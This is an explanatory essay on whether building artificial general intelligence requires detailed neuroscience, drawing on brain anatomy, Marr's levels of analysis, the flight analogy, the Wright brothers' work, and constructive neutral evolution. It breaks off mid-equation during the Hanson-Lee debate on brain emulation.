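# How much of the brain's complexity matters for intelligence, and whether artificial general intelligence requires detailed neuroscience

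## What the question is, and what a reader needs to know about brains

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can. The human brain already does that work, and it is intricate at every scale, from the protein channels in a cell's membrane to the wiring between distant regions. Some of this intricacy may be essential to thinking, while some may exist only because evolution builds on whatever came before, or because a brain has to grow from an embryo and keep its cells alive. Researchers disagree about how much is essential, and therefore about whether anyone must work out the brain's fine circuitry before building an AGI.

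Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount of it arises because people use "needed", "understand" and "general intelligence" to mean different things.

### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell that specialises in passing on electrical signals. Inputs to its branches, the dendrites, raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and happens either in full or not at all. The spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next cell more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with activity. Most neuroscientists think these changes are the main physical basis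 of learning, though some disagree.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond to their inputs. Glia, the brain's other large family of cells, feed neurons, clear away used chemicals and wrap many axons in an insulating sheath. Researchers still argue about whether glia also compute.

*The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the usual figure of 86 billion neurons, along with about 84 billion other cells, most of them glia. The neuron count comes from the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that so small a sample gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. The only other whole-brain count Goriely could find, of five women aged 71 to 84, gives 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, has since defended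 the usual figure, even though Lent's own group produced the lower count. A difference of this size doesn't affect any of the arguments about AGI.

Synapse totals are even rougher. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives about 7,000 connections for an average cortical neuron and 150 trillion in all, while Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) gives roughly 100 trillion. One way to estimate the total is to multiply a neuron count by an average number of synapses per neuron, so the errors in both carry over. *On human nanoscale synaptome* also halves the product, on the grounds that each synapse joins two neurons.

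The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is less than three millimetres thick and holds about 16 billion neurons, or 19 per cent of the brain's neurons. Language, planning and most conscious perception depend on it. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which is best known for helping to coordinate movement. Other regions lie beneath the cortex. The hippocampus is important for forming new memories and the striatum for choosing actions. The hypothalamus and brainstem regulate breathing, hunger and sleep, and produce many reactions that need no learning, such as goosebumps in the cold.

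### The artificial neuron

The unit in most artificial networks is far simpler:

h = σ(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

The unit multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ to get its output h. A common choice of σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the output is 1. If the second weight becomes −4, the sum drops to −0.5 and the output is 0.

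Neuroscientists call this a point neuron, because all the inputs arrive at a single point. In the usual analogy, a weight stands for the strength of a synapse, and the inputs and output stand for firing rates. The formula leaves out the timing of individual spikes, the different types of cell, neuromodulators, and dendrites, which in a real neuron do some processing before signals reach the cell body. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, call such units "dramatic oversimplifications of real neurons". Hardly anyone disputes that description, but researchers disagree about whether the simplification loses anything that general intelligence requires.

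Engineers connect very large numbers of these units in layers and usually start with random weights. To train the network, they run an example through it and measure the error in its output as a single number, the loss L. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much L would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

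w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After enough examples the network can perform the task. Language models learn in this way to predict the next fragment of a text. Patel and colleagues count this among the main differences between artificial networks and brains, which in their account learn through self-organisation and through changes at synapses.

### Relevant to which ability?

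Whether a biological detail matters depends on which ability is in question and how much loss of it is acceptable. Suppose a test gives a score for the ability, and ε is the largest acceptable change in that score. A detail is functionally relevant if changing or removing it shifts the score by more than ε. It is incidental if it can be changed, removed or replaced while the score stays within ε of its original value.

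In the comments on the essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives the example of a worm neuron that releases a molecule. The molecule happens to enlarge a tiny sac inside a cell, which slightly changes how the worm twitches, which might slightly change how visible the worm is to predators in a certain light. Whether we can treat the molecule as a waste product rather than an output of the nervous system depends on the ability in question. The molecule is almost certainly incidental to running away from a predator. But if the ability is leaving as many descendants as possible, there may be no practical way to find out whether the molecule matters, and then no detail is safe to discard.

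Byrnes thinks AGI resembles the running-away case. People can name its targets in advance, such as holding a conversation or inventing a technology, whereas nobody has a list of everything a worm's nervous system does for its reproductive success. Byrnes therefore claims that human intelligence will be easier to understand than a worm with a hundred neurons. A commenter objected that this compares a chosen set of human abilities with the worm's entire design. Byrnes agreed and clarified that the human nervous system is harder to understand when both are judged by the same standard.

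### Needed by the brain and needed for the task

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Researchers have mapped its connections and studied it for decades, and still cannot fully explain how it produces its rhythms. Yet one line of Python can produce a rhythm, as Byrnes remarks, since sin(2πft) oscillates at frequency f.

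So "needed" has two senses. A detail may be needed for a living brain to work, or it may be needed for the task, meaning that any system with the ability must have that detail or a substitute for it. Removing an ion channel might well stop the lobster's rhythm, which would show that the lobster needs the channel, but it wouldn't help a programmer decide what to put in the code.

Byrnes applies the distinction to glia, while admitting to knowing almost nothing about them. Removing the glia from a brain would probably ruin many of its computations, since evolution uses any predictable component available. Had glia never existed, Byrnes guesses, evolution would have produced circuits that did the same jobs without them. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, also by Byrnes, makes a similar distinction among the contents of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Any general intelligence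 plausibly needs an innate drive towards curiosity, at least early in its training, because a learner that knows nothing has no other reason to explore. Byrnes considers hunger, the fear of spiders and social instincts dispensable. On social instincts, Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of them and still understand the world perfectly well.

The lobster example works neatly because everyone already knows that the circuit's purpose is to make a rhythm. One line of code reproduces only that rhythm, and each further requirement, such as changing pace when a hormone arrives, adds to the program. Byrnes claims more generally that wherever a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what that is and write ordinary code that does the same. This assumes that the circuit's useful behaviour is much simpler than its machinery. Byrnes is most confident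 of this for the cortex, and much less so for the brainstem and hypothalamus, where an instinct might help in 500 situations and harm in 499 others without following any simple rule. The assumption is reasonable for the cortex, but it will remain uncertain until someone can state what the cortex computes as plainly as "make a rhythm".

### Three ways to understand a brain

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level is what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses and how it represents information. The implementational level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr thought that studying the parts alone would never explain perception, and compared it to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

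Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, work through an example from the control of eye movements. A network in the brainstem receives signals for how fast the eye should move and produces signals for where it should point. What it computes is integration, the running total of velocity over time:

position(t) = position(0) + ∫ velocity dt

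It computes this function because the eye's position and velocity are related in that way. At the algorithmic level, something must hold the running total. One candidate is a loop in which neurons keep one another active after the input stops. At the implementational level, the network for horizontal eye movements in cats, monkeys and goldfish appears to occupy two particular clusters of brainstem cells.

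Understanding the system can mean different things. The equation is enough for someone who wants a robot eye to point in the right direction, but a neurologist whose patient's gaze drifts needs to know more. This ambiguity may explain why some neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries, while Byrnes, writing around 2020, thought AGI might be a few decades away. Byrnes suspects that those neuroscientists mean understanding every calculation and its physical implementation, and agrees that this would take centuries.

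Even the most abstract level of description can depend on measurements of neurons. Theorists inferred that the eye-movement network performs integration partly from electrical recordings, which had shown velocity signals going in and position signals coming out. Some philosophers of science go further and regard Marr's upper levels as sketches of a mechanism that are incomplete until someone describes its parts. Bechtel and Shagrir disagree and argue that each level explains something the others leave out. This debate is about what it takes to explain a brain. Building a machine with the same ability may require much less, because many procedures can compute the same function and many kinds of hardware can run the same procedure.

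### Necessary, useful, sufficient

People often run together three claims about detailed neuroscience and AGI.

One is that detailed neuroscience is necessary for building an AGI. The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston*, an essay written when the chess computer Deep Blue was a standard example of AI, presented an extreme form of this view, that the way to build AGI was with artificial brain tissue and that computers were the wrong approach. Milder forms appeal to people who are struck by how much of the brain remains unexplained. This claim matters so much to forecasts because, if it is true and explaining the brain will take centuries, AGI is centuries away too.

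A weaker claim is that neuroscience is useful for building AGI. Researchers who work across neuroscience and AI, such as Patel and colleagues, tend to hold this view. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* argues that evolution may have given the brain many specialised cost functions (the counterpart of the loss in an artificial network) that train different parts of the cortex. A forum post, *Synthetic Neuroscience*, recommends studying the brain as the surest route to AGI, because it is the only working example of human-level general intelligence. That is a reason to prefer this route, but it does not rule out others. Byrnes, who expects AGI to borrow the brain's main algorithms but not its spikes, also holds the weaker view.

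The remaining claim, held by advocates of whole brain emulation, is that a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain would be enough for AGI. Whole brain emulation means running a particular brain's parts and connections as software. A brain could be copied without being understood, just as a scribe can copy a page in an unfamiliar language. But a scribe who cannot tell letters from stains has to reproduce both, and someone copying a brain would likewise have to reproduce any detail they could not identify as incidental. Byrnes doubts that a scan of every neuron and synapse would capture a person faithfully enough to preserve their personality. Preserving a personality requires a much more accurate copy than general intelligence does, so this doubt bears more on preserving a particular person than on building an AGI.

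Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another. A successful brain emulation would show that copying the brain is enough to produce intelligence, but not whether something simpler would also work. An AI technique borrowed from the brain shows that neuroscience was useful, though someone might have found the technique without it.

### Which AGI?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and rejects this description, partly because it leaves out physical tasks, and favours definitions based on how fast a system adapts to new tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed one such definition, in which intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

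The choice of definition affects which parts of the brain matter for AGI. A machine that needs a thousand lifetimes of reading to reach human skill still qualifies under Hassabis's definition, so a brain mechanism that contributes only quick learning is incidental. Under Chollet's definition, an AGI may well need that mechanism or a replacement for it. The definition also affects whether existing systems qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checked the claim against several families of definition, and only the performance-based family supported it.

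*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) falls somewhere between the two. It defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores ten abilities separately, each worth 10 per cent of the total, so that strength in one cannot hide a gap in another. GPT-5, a 2025 model long since overtaken by newer ones, scored 57 per cent overall and zero on storing new long-term memories. A system that kept good written notes might manage many of Hassabis's tasks without that ability, but it would still fail this test. Anyone who adopts this definition therefore has more reason to care how brains turn experience into lasting memory. The definition leaves out motor skill and touch, so much of what the cerebellum does for movement is incidental under it. None of these definitions includes consciousness, and whether an AGI would be conscious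 is a separate question.

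## The precedent of flight: what aeroplanes did and did not take from birds

Aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping. For more than forty years, writers on AI have drawn different lessons from this about how closely a thinking machine must resemble a brain.

### What people use the analogy to argue

The comparison between neurons and feathers comes from Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, where he argues about explanation that the shapes of feathers and wings make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics. He reached this view partly through disappointment with his own 1969 theory that the cerebellum is a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million Purkinje cells (a type of large neuron) can learn more than 200 patterns. He later realised that the theory, even if correct, did not show how to program a mechanical arm. An accurate account of a brain circuit may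 therefore be of very little use to an engineer. But Marr did not claim that feathers are useless, or that a flying machine can do without them.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig draw on the analogy in their widely used AI textbook to criticize the Turing test as a goal for the field. They write that artificial flight succeeded when inventors stopped imitating birds and took up wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They joke that no aeronautics textbook defines the field's goal as building a machine that pigeons would mistake for a pigeon. The Turing test similarly judges a machine by whether people mistake it for a human.

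Ford (2019) makes the same complaint about the test and adds that laws of thought apply to any reasoner, just as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing. That addition assumes a lot, because nobody has written down laws of thought that an AGI designer could calculate with, as aircraft designers do with the laws of aerodynamics.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks used a story about flight to mock fellow AI researchers who tried to reproduce the most visible products of human thought, such as reasoning with symbols. Flight researchers from the 1890s travel forward in time and spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They go home inspired and start copying what they saw, including the seats and the double-glazed windows. The story is just as much a problem for anyone who recommends studying the brain because it is the only working example of general intelligence, since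 the time travellers also had a working example and could not tell which parts kept it in the air.

### Kokotajlo's argument about forecasts

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used flight to argue against the common claim that advanced AI must be far away because the brain is so complex, efficient and mysterious. Kokotajlo was forecasting transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI would not need the full range of human abilities.

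The essay sets two imaginary debates side by side. Shorty expects success soon, and Longs doesn't.

| | AI, around 2020 | Flying machines, late 1800s |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty | Brains are giant neural networks, so giant artificial networks should be able to match them. | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so winged machines that paddle through the air should be able to fly. |
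| Longs | Brains probably don't learn by backpropagation. Glia and the chemistry inside cells may matter, and artificial networks have neither. | Birds flap, while machines have propellers and fixed wings. Air seeping between the feathers may matter, and machines have no counterpart. |
| Shorty | The key variables are size and training time. Once a network matches a human brain in size and a human lifetime in training, the details should take only a few years. | The key variables are the power and weight of the engine. Once engines match bird muscle, the details should take only a few years. |
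| Longs | Brains learn from less data, and nobody knows why. Evolution took billions of generations to produce humans. | Birds soar without flapping and steer without crashing, and nobody knows how. Evolution took billions of generations to produce birds. |

Longs's worries about birds were reasonable at the time, but people built aeroplanes anyway. Kokotajlo concludes that similar worries about brains are almost no evidence about when AI will arrive, because evolution tends to produce complex designs even where simple ones would work. The brain would look just as complicated even if a simple network ten times its size could match it.

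We can check Shorty's forecast about flight. Kokotajlo guessed that the key variable was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for historical engines. The figures show the ratio improving over time, with powered flight arriving at about the point where engines match bird muscle.

Basic mechanics explains why this ratio is important. In level flight, lift equals the aircraft's weight W, and thrust equals the drag D. Pushing against that drag at speed v takes power Dv. If the propeller turns a fraction η of the engine's power P into useful work, then

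P/W = v / (η × L/D)

where L/D is the lift that the aircraft gets for each unit of drag. A clumsy aircraft with half the L/D needs twice as much power for its weight at the same speed, but with that much power it will still fly. Kokotajlo expects size and training time to do the same for AI, making up for designs that are cruder than the brain's. This doesn't mean that enlarging a bad design will make it work. As Kokotajlo says, an engine a hundred times more powerful would not have rescued Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine. But it would have allowed many more designs to work, so someone would have found one more easily.

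The data behind the graph are rough. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, many of the steam figures include the weight of a whole locomotive, and the figure for birds comes from one species. These problems are unlikely to change the overall pattern. The choice of variable is a bigger worry. Kokotajlo chose it before collecting the data, which is some reassurance, but he did so more than a century after the outcome was known. A forecaster in 1890 would have had to choose among several plausible variables.

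Wilbur Wright focused instead on balance, which does not appear in the equation above. In his 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, he argued that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines. Nearly eight years earlier, an 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground and reached at least 30 miles an hour, but nobody could balance or steer it. Once someone solved that problem, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

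Kokotajlo replies that insight and experiment determined who flew first, while engines determined the decade in which it happened. The dates fit this fairly well. If Wilbur was right about engines, the problem of control held up flight for about ten years. A ten-year delay would matter a good deal to an AGI forecast, though it is far shorter than the centuries some people expect neuroscience to need.

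### A test for appeals to the brain

Kokotajlo turns the argument into a test. Suppose someone points to a property X of the brain that nobody knows how to build, and concludes that advanced AI is a long way off. They need to show two things:

- AI of the relevant kind cannot do without X.
- Engineers will not work out how to provide X soon after networks match the brain in size and training time.

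The first requirement is roughly that X is needed for the task. Most experiments on brains can only show that the brain needs X, so they don't meet this requirement. The second requirement is about timing, and even an essential property can fail it. Flying machines needed control, for example, but inventors worked it out quickly once they had good enough engines.

Early aeroplanes flew without the energy efficiency of birds, though a bird that wasteful would probably starve. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) measures efficiency as the mass a flyer carries multiplied by the distance it travels per joule. In kilogram-metres per joule, the Wright Flyer of 1903 scores about 0.04, a Boeing 747 scores 0.61 and a wandering albatross scores about 2.2, so the first successful aeroplane was roughly fifty times less efficient than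 the albatross.

When AI Impacts first published its comparison, the best animal beat the best machine by a factor of between two and eight. Katja Grace summarised the result in *Flights of wonder* as "Evolution mostly won". In 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft, which scores about 112, fifty times the albatross's score. If the measure counts distance but not the weight carried, the monarch butterfly still beats the Zephyr by a factor of about 200. AI Impacts calls this weak evidence, since it covers only two animals and ten machines, and none of them evolved or was built purely to score well on these measures. The scores also leave out the energy that the animals take from moving air and the Zephyr from sunlight. Still, the gap between the Wright Flyer and the albatross is so large that Kokotajlo's point about efficiency holds.

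The test is demanding for Longs and easy on Shorty. Failing to show that X is necessary doesn't show that X is unnecessary. Shorty also needs to argue that size and training time are the key variables, and Kokotajlo admits that the essay doesn't supply that argument. Kokotajlo also doesn't think that every appeal to the brain must fail, and takes most seriously the appeal to its ability to learn from little data.

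Kokotajlo calls the precedent of flight only "weak evidence" for Shorty and asks for studies of other cases in which people tried to build something nature already had. The evidence would be strong if flight turned out to be typical. This assessment seems about right, given a single example. The case against lazy appeals to complexity is much stronger than the case for any particular date for artificial general intelligence.

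### What the Wright brothers learned from birds

Wilbur Wright's letters show that he studied birds, which complicates the accounts in Ford and the textbook of inventors who turned away from them. In an 1899 letter to the Smithsonian Institution, which an online museum reproduces in *Information, Please*, he called birds "the most perfectly trained gymnasts in the world" and doubted that people would ever equal them. The same museum's *Afflicted with the Belief* reproduces his letter of May 1900 to Octave Chanute, an older experimenter with gliders. Wilbur had watched buzzards recover after a gust tipped them sideways, and believed that they did it by twisting their wingtips in opposite directions. This, he wrote, turned the bird into "an animated windmill", rolling about a line from head to tail.

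According to Callander (1989), in *The Critical Twist*, Orville Wright later said he could not think of anything original that he and his brother had learned from birds. He compared learning from birds to learning magic from a magician, where you notice the important movements only once you know the trick.

Wilbur's letters are better evidence, because they predate both the first powered flight and the patent disputes over who had thought of wing-twisting first. But they don't prove that he got the idea from the buzzards, since he had also read a book on how birds move their wings, and other inventors had already proposed twisting the wings of a machine. Orville's remark also makes sense as a warning about biology in general. Studying an animal may be more useful for confirming an idea than for finding one, because an observer who doesn't know what to look for can't tell which details matter.

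Soaring buzzards also seemed to Wilbur to show "the partial needlessness of motors", and he told Chanute that flight chiefly needed skill rather than machinery. Both practice and a motor turned out to be essential.

Twisting the wings solved the problem of balancing larger machines in stronger winds. Wright and Wright explain in *The Early History of the Airplane* that earlier glider pilots kept their balance by shifting their bodies. But a pilot has only so much weight and can move it only so far, while the forces that upset a machine grow with its wing area and the wind speed. If the pilot instead twists the wings so that one side meets the air at a steeper angle, that side gets more lift and rises. The correcting force comes from the wind and grows in the same proportion as the disturbance.

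Other experimenters had put the weight far below the wings, hoping that it would hang there like a pendulum, but it swung and made the machine unstable. Kokotajlo made a related mistake more than a century later, when imagining a crude flying machine that would need little insight if engines were powerful enough. The machine had rotors, and its low centre of gravity would not have kept it upright. Kokotajlo has since admitted the error, but it still suggests that the control problem is easy to underestimate.

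Wilbur found a way to build the twist while talking to a customer in the brothers' bicycle shop. According to the Smithsonian's *Wing Warping*, he picked up an empty cardboard inner-tube box and noticed that squeezing opposite corners twisted it without crushing it. A pair of wings, one above the other, could twist in the same way. The brothers tested this on a kite in 1899 and called it wing warping.

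On a full-size glider, warping alone could make a wing sink when it should have risen. The wing at the steeper angle met more air resistance and slowed down, and the loss of speed could reduce its lift by more than the steeper angle had increased it. A fixed vertical fin at the back made the glider, in the brothers' words, "absolutely dangerous". The brothers solved this with a movable rudder that worked together with the warping. They could not copy this from birds, which have no upright rudder. In 1905 they separated the two controls so that the pilot could move each independently. Callander regards this as the last basic ingredient of a modern plane.

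Aeroplanes eventually dropped even the twisting wing. In 1904 the French experimenter Robert Esnault-Pelterie worried that twisting would weaken the wings, so he made them rigid and added small, separate moving surfaces, which became known as ailerons. Ailerons have the same effect on balance as twisting the wings. An aeroplane had to be able to roll on command, but it didn't need flexible wingtips to do so.

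### What the wind tunnel supplied

In 1901 the Wright brothers built a glider using the wing curve of the German gliding pioneer Otto Lilienthal. They gave it 308 square feet of wing, nearly twice the area of their previous machine, but it still lifted far less than they had calculated. They concluded that the published tables of air pressure were wrong. Recognised authorities differed by 50 per cent even on the simplest measurement, the force of wind on a flat plate facing straight into it.

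The Wright brothers made their own measurements in a wind tunnel during the autumn and winter of 1901–02. They tabulated nearly 50 surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees. One result was so strange that they almost disbelieved it. The pressure on a square plate was greater at 30 degrees than at 45. Their figures implied that a weather vane carrying two plates would not point straight into the wind, and a test confirmed this. The following autumn they made nearly 1,000 glides in a new machine, which further confirmed the tables. In a 1919 letter published by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Orville said that this laboratory work had made their first powered aeroplane possible.

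The Wrights departed further from birds by using fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust, whereas a bird's wings provide both. They treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral, and after months of argument they could design one from calculation alone. Their propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Hiram Maxim or Samuel Langley, two better-funded rivals, had achieved. In the equation above, raising η by a third cuts the engine power an aircraft needs by a quarter. Better theory and a more powerful engine can therefore substitute for each other, which supports Kokotajlo's claim about brute force but also shows that insight can reduce how much force is needed.

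The aeroplane that flew in December 1903 lacked a bird's flapping, feathers, folding wings and ability to take off from almost anywhere. It did have curved wings and twisting wingtips, though later aeroplanes dropped the twisting. Its designers needed to know how much lift a given curve produces at a given angle. They did not need to know how air moves between a buzzard's feathers, or to have a full explanation of lift, which mathematicians were still working out. For AGI, this suggests that engineers may be able to ignore most of the brain's fine detail but still need reliable knowledge of what makes a system intelligent. A large enough computer would not supply that knowledge by itself, although it would make experiments easier to run and mistakes easier to recover from.

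### Where flight and intelligence differ

Anyone watching could tell whether a flying machine flew. The Wrights counted 12 seconds in the air as their first flight because the machine took off under its own power, held its speed on a level course and landed without being wrecked. Intelligence has no single test like this, as the competing definitions of AGI show.

How much of a bird engineers can leave out depends on what the aircraft has to do. The engineer David Lentink, whose laboratory built a robot with pigeon-like wings, told the magazine Discover that pigeons cope with city gusts and turbulence in which flying robots struggle. Bild notes in *Taking Flight Lessons from Nature* that aeroplanes fly higher and faster than birds, but birds remain far more nimble. Inventors in 1900 might have had to copy much more of the bird if they had been trying to cross a gusty street and land on a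 branch. General intelligence covers many abilities, and a detail of the brain that looks incidental could turn out to matter for any of them.

Flight may also be easier to achieve than human-level intelligence. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so there are evidently several ways to do it, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once. This is only a modest reason for caution about the analogy, since there may have been little selection for such intelligence in other species.

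Engineers can sometimes manage without either the biological detail or a theory. Ships' propellers do the job of a fish's tail, but when the Wrights looked for a theory of them, they found that marine engineers had only rules of thumb after a century of use. Those were enough for ships, because a ship with a poor propeller still floats and is merely slow. The Wrights had much less room for error because their machine was heavy and its engine was small.

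Ammonia production is a closer match to Kokotajlo's argument. Some bacteria make ammonia from nitrogen in the air at ordinary temperatures, using an enzyme whose detailed structure chemists first worked out in 1992. Factories had been making it since 1913 by forcing nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst at high pressure and several hundred degrees. This method is cruder than the enzyme's, but people could develop it without understanding the enzyme.

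Self-copying machines are a counterexample. A bacterium can build another bacterium from simple chemicals, but engineers have never built an artificial machine of that size that can copy itself. They can already make extremely small, precise parts, and more precision might not help much, because someone who could place every atom in a cubic millimetre of matter would still have to know where to put them. There is also no obvious resource they could simply add more of, as aeroplane designers could add engine power. Aeroplanes and ammonia come to mind easily because they worked, so a fair count would have to include the projects that people gave up on.

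## Arguments from evolution and signal processing

Kokotajlo's test for appeals to the brain rests on a claim about evolution: that human brains would look just as intricate even if a much simpler design could do the same thinking. If so, their intricacy tells us very little. Let E be the fact that brains are intricate. Then

odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E | intelligence requires intricacy) / P(E | a simple design would do)

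If intelligence requires intricacy, E is certain. Suppose E would still have a 90 per cent chance if a simple design were enough. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so E should move someone who started at even odds to only 53 per cent confidence that intelligence requires intricacy. The 90 per cent figure is illustrative, and the argument depends on whether the true figure is anywhere near that high.

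### Why evolution would build an intricate brain anyway

Kokotajlo gives five reasons to think it is. The simplest is that evolved creatures are usually hard to understand, even when a simple machine can do the same job. Before the Wright brothers flew, people watched buzzards soar without flapping, but few realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways. Aeroplanes now cross oceans, although there is still no complete theory of flapping flight.

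A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and be too big for the birth canal. Natural selection therefore favours modules that produce the same ability with fewer neurons. It also favours making some behaviour instinctive, because learning from experience takes time, and an animal with a childhood ten times longer has many more chances to be eaten before it breeds.

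Evolution also needs almost no extra resources to find such tricks. Populations of millions reproduce for millions of generations anyway, and every individual tests a slightly different brain.

Kokotajlo's last reason is that a very capable brain with no instincts might learn superbly but never try to reproduce. Perhaps most of the brain's complexity exists to make people seek food, mates and children, and adds nothing to their abilities.

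These reasons have different consequences for an engineer. If a module exists to save neurons, an engineer with a large enough computer can leave it out, but one with a smaller computer may need it or a substitute. We can't determine from Kokotajlo's argument how large the computer must be. An urge to raise children, however, is incidental to proving theorems on a computer of any size.

### Parts that become necessary without helping

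Most of Kokotajlo's reasons assume that the brain's complications benefit the organism. Biologists have described another way for complexity to build up, in which it need not provide any benefit. Stoltzfus (1999) set out the idea in *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution*, and Gray, Lukeš and colleagues (2010) argued in *Irremediable complexity?* that it may explain some of the complicated machinery in cells.

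Suppose protein A does a job by itself, and protein B, which works elsewhere in the cell, happens to stick to A with no benefit. Then a mutation damages A so that it would lose its shape on its own, but B holds it in place. Since the mutation does no harm, it can spread through the population by chance (genetic drift). From then on, A cannot work without B. The cell does the job no better than before, but it now needs two proteins instead of one, and natural selection will remove any new mutation that separates them.

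Lukeš, Archibald and colleagues (2011), in *How a Neutral Evolutionary Ratchet Can Build Cellular Complexity*, give a probable example from the fungus *Neurospora*. Certain stretches of its RNA once cut themselves out of a longer molecule unaided, but now need help from a protein that also helps make other proteins. Lukeš and colleagues argue that the protein probably began helping before the RNA lost this ability, because a fungus with broken RNA and no such help would have been at a serious disadvantage. Biologists used to suppose that the RNA broke first and the protein then evolved to compensate.

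A single step like this could reverse. Complexity accumulates because there are usually more ways to add a dependency than to lose one. Stoltzfus works this out for trypanosomes, single-celled parasites in which some genes have lost letters that the cell puts back after copying the gene into RNA. A short guide molecule shows it where they go. Suppose one guide can repair n sites, and mutations delete letters r times as often as they insert them. Once a gene has lost one letter, only an insertion at that exact site can undo the loss, while a deletion at any of the other n − 1 sites adds a second. A second loss is therefore r(n − 1) times more likely than a return to none. With n = 12 and r = 4, that is 44 times. In the long run, the chance of finding no missing letters at all is

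(r + 1)⁻ⁿ = 5⁻¹², or about one in 244 million.

In one species of trypanosome, Lukeš and colleagues count 2,965 insertions and 318 deletions, carried out with more than 1,000 guides and over 70 proteins. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021) write in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* that the resulting proteins are equivalent to those that related species make without this editing.

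This example shows how an organism can come to depend on a part that the task never required. An experimenter who disabled the trypanosome's editing machinery would find that the cell could no longer make essential proteins, and might wrongly conclude that making those proteins always requires such machinery. Similarly, if a neuron stops working when a molecule is removed, researchers may wrongly conclude that the neuron's task requires that molecule.

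Selection can remove a useless complication only if its disadvantage is large enough. This weakens the objection, raised in a commentary on Gray and colleagues in Evolution and Medicine Review, that selection should eventually remove complications that bring no benefit. Roughly, drift outweighs selection when the disadvantage is much smaller than 1/N, where N is the effective size of the breeding population. For N = 10,000, a common estimate for our ancestors, that means a disadvantage well under one in ten thousand. A large surplus of neurons would have a far larger disadvantage. An extra dependency between two molecules that the cell makes anyway might have almost none, so the theory is more plausible for the chemistry inside neurons than for the number of neurons.

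Nobody has shown that much of the brain arose this way. In *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit (2025) argue that interactions among neurons and glands could trap an animal in needless dependencies, as interactions among proteins can, but they admit that the evidence is limited. A part can also start out useless and acquire a function later, as Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues point out, so its origin doesn't show what it does now.

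### Hanson and Lee on whether a brain can be simplified

The useful parts of a brain may still be impossible to separate from the rest. In *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson argued that the way brains work makes this separation possible. The technology writer Timothy B. Lee, in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, thought it probably wasn't possible. They were debating whole brain emulation, but much of what they wrote also applies to AGI.

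Hanson had suggested in an interview that people could scan a brain and run it as software without understanding how it works. Lee objected, in a post that Hanson quotes, that one computer can emulate another only because people designed them both. The designers specified which details matter, so whoever builds the emulator can ignore the rest. The brain has no such specification, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out, and Lee expected the small errors in each simulated neuron to compound, as they do in a weather forecast.

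Hanson replied that evolution did design brains, in the sense that it put them under enormous pressure to do a particular job, whereas weather has no job. The brain's job is to process signals, which means maintaining a useful relation between inputs and outputs. Any physical device that does this has vastly more physical states than signals. The device would work badly if those other states kept affecting the signals, so both engineers and natural selection have to keep them apart, which Hanson calls decoupling.

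We can write the true output of one part of the brain as

y = f(x, z)

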